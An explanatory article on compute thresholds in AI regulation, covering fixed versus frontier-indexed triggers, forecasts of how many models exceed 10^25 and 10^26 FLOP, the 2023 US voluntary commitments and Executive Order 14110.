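# Fixed and frontier-indexed thresholds in AI regulation

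## What a regulatory threshold fixes, and what moves around it

A threshold in AI regulation determines which AI models or developers are subject to a set of legal duties. These duties are usually to test a model for dangerous abilities, report on it to a government and guard it against theft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. In most AI laws that use thresholds, the quantity is the computation used to train the model, and the value is 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations.

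Other fields have long used thresholds. In the United States, the Federal Reserve applies closer scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties. Because risk rises gradually, every threshold catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. AI adds the problem of speed, since the computation used to train leading language models grows much faster than bank balance sheets. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute updated in November 2026.

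A fixed threshold stays at one absolute figure until someone amends it, so it covers more models each year. A frontier-indexed threshold is set relative to the frontier (the most advanced models at a given date), either by distance or by rank. It covers a steadier number of models but stops covering some that it once covered.

### Why lawmakers count computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. The legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make chip performance the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100,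 a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed, which real training runs do not sustain.

There is no agreed way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning afterward usually added about 1 percent to the total in the models they looked at. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, the total covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In 2024 the choice made little practical difference. But in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed large-scale synthetic data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as complications in the accounting.

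The best argument for using compute as a legal measure is that developers budget for large training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before the model exists. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when a measure can be known its determination time, and it limits which duties a law can attach to that measure. For example, a developer cannot secure a training run against theft if it learns only after release that it had a duty to do so.

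Compute also correlates with ability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which more training compute yields lower loss, the error in a model's predictions. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that cutting it to evade a threshold generally makes the model worse, and that firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Outside checks matter because self-assessment has a poor record. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread non-compliance followed. Compute also tracks cost. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the compute for a final training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and for 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at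 these levels spare universities and most start-ups.

Compute is only loosely related to harm, however. It predicts loss well, but loss predicts ability less well, and ability predicts risk only in combination with who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Ability can also rise abruptly as training compute grows. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Compute figures also leave out how widely people use a model and the growing share of computation that developers spend running models rather than training them.

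Heim and Koessler and Bommasani and colleagues therefore both recommend compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler call it the most suitable measure available, whereas Bommasani and colleagues support it only conditionally and say that a law should not rely on it alone. Because compute can be measured early and at low cost, it does seem to justify a duty to notify a regulator or run tests. These advantages are a much weaker justification for an expensive, permanent duty, because someone then bears the consequences of the filter's errors.

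### Four things a rule can hold constant

A threshold set in FLOP holds only compute constant. Lawmakers may have cared instead about the money spent on a model, what the model can do, or how many models a regulator has to watch. Holding each of these constant would require changing the threshold in a different way.

A compute threshold has to rise to stay at the same training budget, because cheaper hardware lets the same money buy more FLOP each year. It has to fall to stay at the same level of capability, because improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach that level with less compute. It has to follow the frontier upwards to keep the number of covered models constant, at least as long as a similar number of developers stay close to the frontier. A rule by rank, such as "the five largest models", would fix the number exactly.

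A short formula shows how far these lines drift apart. Let F be the compute of the largest training run and L the line. The width of the covered band, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is

W = log10(F/L)

If the frontier, F, is ten times the legal threshold, L, the width of the band, W, is 1. If F is smaller than L, W is negative and the law covers nothing yet. When F grows by a factor f each year and L by a factor l, W increases by log10(f/l) a year. The table shows the results for a frontier that grows 4.5-fold a year, and then with published estimates.

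| What the rule holds constant | Yearly change in the line | Band widens per year (illustrative) | Band widens per year (published estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | none | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Money | rises 1.4-fold | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Capability | falls threefold | 1.13 | 1.10 to 1.15 |
| Distance from the frontier | rises 4.5-fold | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the illustrative column are round numbers chosen to show the mechanism. The 4.5 is the middle of the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI recommended as a summary in 2024. Its current figure is five, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, which would put the widening under a fixed line at 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year. The 1.4 comes from Heim and Koessler, who cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years; Epoch AI now estimates 1.49-fold growth a year since 2023. The threefold fall is the least certain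 of these rates. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubled every eight to nine months, or grew about 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, and that estimate is more than two years old.

Suppose all four lines start at 10^26 FLOP on the same day. After two years at the illustrative rates, the compute line is still at 10^26, and the money line has risen to about 2×10^26. The capability line has dropped to 1.1×10^25, while the frontier line has climbed to 2×10^27, about 180 times the capability line. A developer who finishes a run of 5×10^25 FLOP that day has duties only under the capability line. The four lines would stay together only if hardware prices, methods and the size of the largest run all stopped changing, so a legislature that fixes one quantity allows the other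 three to change, even if it never discussed them.

Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Regulators might raise it once they learn that the models just above it are harmless, or when cheaper hardware brings small firms into scope. They might lower it because algorithmic progress lets smaller training runs produce a worrying ability. But the same progress also makes that ability available to many more developers, including academics and start-ups, and a lower threshold would burden all of them. Heim and Koessler leave the direction open, but they say regulators should have the power to reset even a threshold that moves automatically.

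The growth rates may change. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so growth could slow once runs stop lengthening, unless developers add chips faster. If the frontier stopped moving, the band under a fixed line would stop widening. The band under a line set in money would shrink by about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and the band under a line that falls threefold a year would keep widening by 0.48.

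### The 10^25 line against two real models

Epoch AI estimates that training took 5×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, and about 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the band was log10(5), or 0.7, for Gemini Ultra and 1.7 for Grok 4. It widened by one order of magnitude in nineteen months, or 0.63 a year, close to what the illustrative rate predicts.

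In 2023, Gemini Ultra was 0.7 orders of magnitude above the lower threshold of 10^25 and 0.3 below the higher one of 10^26. Grok 4 was 0.7 above the higher threshold in 2025, so the tenfold difference between the laws amounted to a delay of about a year and a half.

These are outside estimates. Most developers do not disclose the compute used for their leading models, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute partly from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size shifts W by 0.34, about half a year's growth. It would not change the overall pattern over several years, but it could easily determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or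 below it.

Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, although at fivefold growth a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP would have been expected by then, raising W to 2.5. Someone may have completed such a run without disclosing it. Or single runs may have grown more slowly while companies used their computing power for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes laboratories putting a great deal of it into experiments on training methods. There is not enough public information to tell which explanation is right.

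### Which frontier

In the formula, F is the largest training run. "Frontier" also commonly means the most capable model on the market or the most capable model anywhere, and in late 2026 these are different systems.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the most capable released model on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model with the largest known training run, Grok 4, came from a different company and was released sixteen months earlier. Grok 4 did not clearly lead even when it was new. According to Transformer, it was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

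The most capable AI model may not be on the market. In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, but said it did not plan to release the model publicly (R&D World, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*). By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some internal models too dangerous to release, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

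The distinction hardly matters for a fixed threshold, but a frontier-indexed one has to specify its F, and the regulator has to be able to identify it. Anyone with access can test a released model, but the size of a training run usually comes from the developer or from an estimate, and the regulator won't know about an internal model unless a law already requires its owner to report it. If a rule covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and Grok 4 is the reference, the threshold is 5×10^25 FLOP. If a developer has finished a run of 5×10^27 FLOP without disclosing it, the threshold should be 5×10^26, and Grok 4 itself is on the edge of dropping out. A regulator who didn't know about the larger run would keep applying the lower threshold, and only the developer would know it was wrong.

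## How many models cross 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Regulators need to know how many models a fixed threshold will cover so they can plan staffing. Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

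Both groups used the list of notable models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database. A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a record on a recognized benchmark, or has clear historical importance. Because the forecasts share this data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

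### Two ways to forecast the count

Kumar and Manning start from the total computation that developers worldwide will use for AI. They base its growth rate on two estimates. The total training compute of models on the notable list grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while Romeo Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario projected that compute for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and get about 4.1-fold a year. They then assume that 40 percent of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models, research experiments and other uses.

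The next step divides each year's training budget among models of different sizes, where size means training compute. Kumar and Manning found a regular pattern in the data for 2017 to 2023. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest run, the share of the year's training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is roughly

A(m) = m^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models no bigger than a tenth of the largest run use a tenth of the compute. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest run therefore use 90 percent, models in the next order of magnitude down use 9 percent, and so on. In 2023 the first two shares were 90 and 8.6 percent. Each step down has a tenth of the budget, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every order of magnitude contains about the same number of models.

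The number of models depends on how much of the budget the largest run takes. GPT-3 used 46 percent of the training compute on the list in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15 percent in 2022. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5 and 50 percent. In their worked example, with a yearly training budget of 10^30 FLOP, there is room for about five models in each order of magnitude if the largest run takes half the budget, and about 56 if it takes 5 percent. A low share corresponds to a market in which many developers can afford runs near the top. Finally, they draw models at random within each order of magnitude until the models use up its budget. They ran the whole procedure 1,000 times to get their medians and intervals.

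Epoch AI instead starts from the largest training run, estimating its compute by multiplying the money invested in the biggest cluster by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the middle scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and the cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then projects how many notable models will appear each year and how many will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The total grows 18 percent a year, and the number above a tenth grows 11 percent a year, reaching 11 models in 2030. Epoch AI assumes that the remaining models follow the spread of sizes seen between 2010 and 2024.

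In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest training run, so 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In its aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion, 56 models a year come near the largest run, and 528 models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI first assumed a $2 trillion cluster but lowered the figure because it implied too much demand for electricity. Even at $1 trillion, training alone would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while projections for all AI data centers that year center on about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, so 528 is better read as an upper limit than as an alternative to the estimate of 235.

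The table compares the forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's figures come from its middle scenario and are for the start of the following year.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
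| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, but for the end of 2027 Epoch AI's figure is at the very top of Kumar and Manning's interval. This is probably partly because Kumar and Manning assume that the share of compute used for training falls in 2027, whereas Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run keeps growing at its historical rate until 2030.

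### Why growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential

Kumar and Manning's median count of models above 10^25 FLOP rises by 22 in 2025, then by 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years, so it grows faster than linearly. Growth is slower than exponential, because the ratio of each year's total to the previous year's falls from 1.96 to 1.71, 1.52 and 1.41.

Both facts follow from the way Kumar and Manning spread models over sizes. Suppose developers release n new models a year in each order of magnitude, and the largest run is W orders of magnitude above the line. Then

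new models above the line per year ≈ n × W

Kumar and Manning's median for n, counting models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, is about 15. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, W rises by about 0.6 a year, so each year should add about nine more models than the year before. The medians give increases of ten, eight and eight. If W starts at W0 and grows by w a year, the total after t years has grown by about

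n × (W0 × t + w × t²/2)

The squared term makes the total accelerate, but a square always falls behind an exponential in the end.

The result depends on n staying about the same. If more companies could afford runs near the top each year, n would rise and the count could grow much faster. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario assumes that both the number of models near the top and the total number of models rise quickly. Its middle scenario assumes slower growth in both, and the count above 10^26 also accelerates but grows more slowly than an exponential.

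If a regulator raised the threshold tenfold, the number of models above it would return to its previous level in about two years and then keep rising. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, close to the 77 they expected above 10^25 at the end of 2026. They similarly expect 27 models above 10^27 at the end of 2028, compared with 24 above 10^26 two years earlier.

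Changing the assumptions changes the totals but not the shape of the curve. If Dean's slower growth rate gets 90 percent of the weight, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 falls from 165 to 150. With equal weights, it rises to 195. If developers put 70 to 90 percent of their compute into training, as in an economic model by Epoch AI, the median is 221. More recent evidence points to slower growth in total AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. AI work cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long, so 4.1-fold growth now looks high. At 2.5-fold growth, W would widen by 0.4 a year, unless developers put a rising share of their compute into their largest runs.

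### The forecasts against the observed count

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023 and comparing the results with the number of models on the list above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All twelve observed counts fell within their 90 percent intervals. For the end of 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 models above 10^23, and the list had 54. Above 10^25, the interval was zero to five, and the list had four.

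This test is fairly easy because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all the years they tested, and because the count above 10^25 was zero in three of the four years. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would appear in 2024 above each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. Epoch AI made these predictions by directly extending the past trend in training compute, so the tests provide little evidence about its assumptions on investment.

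Early counts match Kumar and Manning's forecast well. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the forecast's median of 23, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run to match the data. The count was about 30 in April 2025 and 33 in mid-2025, the latest total on Epoch AI's page for this threshold. The mid-2025 count is about what Kumar and Manning expected, since their median for the end of 2025 is 45.

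The total of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, and Epoch AI includes them because of how well the models perform and how much hardware their developers own. Another six entries lie between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so a small error would put them below the threshold. One of these is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. That implies 8.4×10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that amount. One model on the list, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. If all of them were above it, the count would be 55.

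Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP. The mid-2025 list has two: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 used between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so it may fall below the threshold. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Kumar and Manning expected three to eleven by the end of 2025, so the known total is at the bottom of their interval.

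By late 2026 the forecasts have become almost impossible to check, because Epoch AI's table of models released up to June 2026 has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table does have estimates above 10^25 for Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which are missing from the list of 33. Adding them brings the known totals to 36 models above 10^25 and three above 10^26, compared with median forecasts of 77 and 24 for the end of 2026. Either slower growth or less disclosure could explain the gap, as with the apparent stall in the largest run.

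Open-weight models are easier to assess because their developers usually publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Even so, the estimates can be too uncertain to show which side of a threshold a model is on. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, at 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the EU's 10^25 threshold. It labels this estimate "Likely", which it defines as accurate to within a factor of ten. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, is labeled "Speculative", meaning accurate to within a factor of 30. The low end of that range is below 2×10^25 FLOP, so even this run is not certain to have exceeded 10^26.

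### Why a count of models is not a count of covered models

A perfect list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP would still differ from the list of models to which legal duties apply. Some differences make the forecasts too low, and others make them too high.

The notability criteria could make the projected counts too low. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 counted as notable and only 84 had a specific compute estimate. Its projection for a threshold that far below the frontier could therefore be a quarter of the true number. The undercount is small near the largest training run, where almost every model attracts attention, but a fixed threshold falls further below the largest run as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning's median projection is three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would leave the EU's 10^25 threshold about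 three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

To see how much this could matter, Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with more of the compute going to smaller models. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 359, and the upper end of the interval rises to 637. This correction is probably too large. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and with hardware getting 1.4 times cheaper a year, a 10^25 FLOP run would still cost about $1.8 million in 2028, enough to qualify as notable on cost alone. The bigger difficulty would therefore be finding out that the run took place and how much compute it used.

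The law applies to a model whether or not outsiders can estimate its compute, but missing estimates make forecasting harder. In 2023, Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of 70 notable base models (models that come from a training run of their own). It judged that leaving out the others would make little difference to its projections. That was reasonable in May 2025, but it is harder to accept now that so many leading models have no estimate.

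Variants of the same model complicate the count further. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A law that treats each released version as a separate model would produce a higher number. However, outsiders cannot always tell which models share a training run. Epoch AI's list of 33 has separate entries for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one run three times. The same question arises for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within about six months.

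Companies that modify someone else's model can also take on duties. Under EU guidelines that Epoch AI cites, a modified model counts as a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler looked at used far less than a third, so the rule probably added few models when they wrote. Kumar and Manning leave out modified models and note that the true number of covered models could therefore be higher.

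In the amended text of the EU's AI Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model available only in China is therefore outside the Act, however much compute was used to train it. Four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and neither forecast excludes models that never reach Europe. Another three, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video, and Kumar and Manning consider it unclear whether such models count as general-purpose under the Act.

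Both forecasts also count every model released to date, including those later withdrawn, so the 2028 total will still include GPT-4, released in March 2023. A regulator that oversees only models in use would have fewer to deal with, and the difference will grow as developers retire older models. The regulation might also reduce the number, if developers hold models back or train them just below the threshold to avoid the duties. Neither forecast includes an estimate of that effect.

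Legal duties fall on companies, which are far fewer than models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that has set up testing and reporting for one model can probably reuse much of that work for the next, so doubling the number of models would not double its costs. The burden would grow faster if the new models came from companies with no such process. Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as a subject for further work.

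An official list would remove much of this uncertainty for the EU. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission can ask developers for the compute figures that Epoch AI has to estimate.

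## The White House in 2023: from a relative trigger to 10^26 FLOP

The United States tried a frontier-indexed threshold in July 2023, three months before it adopted a fixed one. On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the announcement notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models.

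The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight promises, five of which apply only to models or systems "within scope". For those models and systems, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm test each major release for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), guard unreleased weights (a model's trained parameters) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images and to publish reports on what the models can and cannot do. The other three promises, to share information about risks, research harms to society and build AI for problems such as climate change, apply regardless of which models a company makes.

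A model was in scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as the models a new one had to surpass, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. It has no test for overall power, so each company had to judge its own models.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the benchmark stays at GPT-4, and the commitments set a fixed capability threshold that more models pass every year. If it refers to the day of each release, the commitments cover only models more capable than any before them. In late 2026, a new model that matched GPT-6 Astra would be far above GPT-4 but behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it would be in scope on the first reading and out of scope on the second. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the ambiguity could matter for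 years.

A relative trigger gives up less protection for some duties than for others. Companies red-team a model mostly around its release, so they have already tested a record-setting model by the time a better one replaces it. A relative trigger is less suited to the marking of synthetic images, because a convincing fake does harm whether or not its generator is the best on the market. The promise to mark such images did not cover any new image generator that was no better than DALL-E 2.

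### "Exceeds" and "matches or exceeds"

Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not apply to new systems that were only as capable as GPT-4. A company could therefore catch up with the leader without taking on any model-specific duties, which favors firms that let a rival release first.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded later that month, also defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this wording excludes every model already on the market, since none can exceed the best of them. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, instead defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. It gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude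 and Bard as examples. The three companies that made these models therefore already had frontier AI under the UK definition, but the July commitments covered none of their models until one of the companies released a better one.

The definitions also differ on whether a model must be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The UK document excludes DALL-E 3 because the model's range is too narrow, whereas the July commitments include image generators and set a separate benchmark for them.

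In September 2023 eight more companies made commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but with a different scope from July's. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers any model that is more powerful overall than the same company's most advanced model. The change was probably a concession to how far the newcomers were from the frontier, because under the July wording a company that never overtook GPT-4 would have had no models in scope.

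The table applies the three definitions to invented models. The best model on the market scores 100 on some agreed test of overall ability.

| New model | Exceeds the industry's best (US, July) | Matches or exceeds the industry's best (UK) | Exceeds the company's own best (US, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new model: 110, previous best 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rival's new model: 100, previous best 90 | no | yes | yes |
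| Small firm's new model: 60, previous best 50 | no | no | yes |
| Leader's cheaper model: 95, previous best 100 | no | no | no |

The September wording covers the most companies, but its coverage depends little on how dangerous a model is. It covers the small firm's model at 60 but not the leader's at 95.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require companies to report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report training they were doing or planning, who held the resulting weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and what red-teaming had found.

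These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined largely by capability. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

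A company cannot test a planned model for any of this, so the order also needed a measure available before training. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not get below the threshold by switching number formats.

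Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center with fast internal connections, equivalent to about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have to be reported, but it could still train a reportable model in almost four months.

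For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so the biological threshold was roughly ten times stricter relative to the compute these models typically use. By July 2024, one biological model had already exceeded it, according to an outside estimate. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed that year, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

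Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology. Researchers have not established scaling laws for biological tools as firmly as for language models, and data quality matters much more. The lower figure was a reasonable precaution if a small specialized model could be dangerous, but compute was weaker evidence of danger for biological tools than for general-purpose models.

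The general threshold was above the training compute of every known model. GPT-4 had used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a fifth of the threshold, and Gemini Ultra reached half of it that December. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model to cross the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The White House then ordered a review of all agency actions taken under the revoked order. Commerce had not replaced the interim figures before the revocation, although it issued an export rule with a moving threshold in January 2025.

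The general threshold therefore covered no known released model in the nearly fifteen months the order was in force. The reporting rule may still have had an effect, because it also applied to planned or ongoing training. xAI probably did much of Grok-3's training before the revocation, and the duty to report would have applied to that work.

### Thresholds above, at and below the frontier

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to put a compute threshold and give a range for each as of mid-2024. They use "frontier" to mean the largest training runs.

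| Position | Range in mid-2024 | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | the next models may have new and unpredictable dangerous capabilities | may miss existing models that are risky |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | current models may show warning signs, and governments may want to check developers' claims | covers more models that may prove harmless |
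| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | leaves a wide margin of safety | burdens many developers and the regulator |

Executive Order 14110 set its general threshold above the frontier. This suited the aim of learning about new models early without placing duties on developers of existing ones. Heim and Koessler approve of using compute for this purpose because the order required companies to report but did not directly require them to test or secure their models. They expect that having to report on safety measures would still push companies to adopt them, because a company with none to report would look irresponsible.

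Heim and Koessler say a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after its developer has improved it. That is a demanding condition, because improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to estimates they cite. At the low end, those improvements could bring a model of GPT-4's size up to the level of an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about one order of magnitude lower. The order's reporting section gives no reason for choosing 10^26, so it is hard to say whether the drafters had allowed for such improvements.

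A fixed threshold's position in this scheme changes as the frontier advances. At the growth rates given earlier, a threshold set just above the frontier would be at the frontier as soon as a developer crossed it, and below the frontier about a year and a half later. Judging by Grok 4, still the largest known training run, 10^26 FLOP is now at the frontier. If the order had stayed in force without an update, its threshold, which was meant for the next generation of models, would now apply to current ones.

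Commerce could have prevented this by raising the figure, but the order did not require it to follow the frontier. Commerce was to update the conditions "as needed", so it could also have kept the figure or lowered it. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler considered it an open question whether the United States would keep its threshold above the frontier.

The July commitments and the order both targeted the next generation of models in 2023, but they would soon have covered different models. Once one developer had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, a second developer that did the same would also have had to report under the order, even if its model was no better than the first. On the record-setting reading of the July commitments, the second model would be out of scope. The commitments can also cover a model that the order's threshold may miss. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, so it exceeds the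 July 2023 benchmark, but it is not among the models that Epoch AI estimates to be above 10^26 FLOP.

### How federal policy selects companies in 2026

Federal policy now uses a capability threshold for one kind of risk and a list of signatories for a wider set of safety measures, but neither is compulsory.

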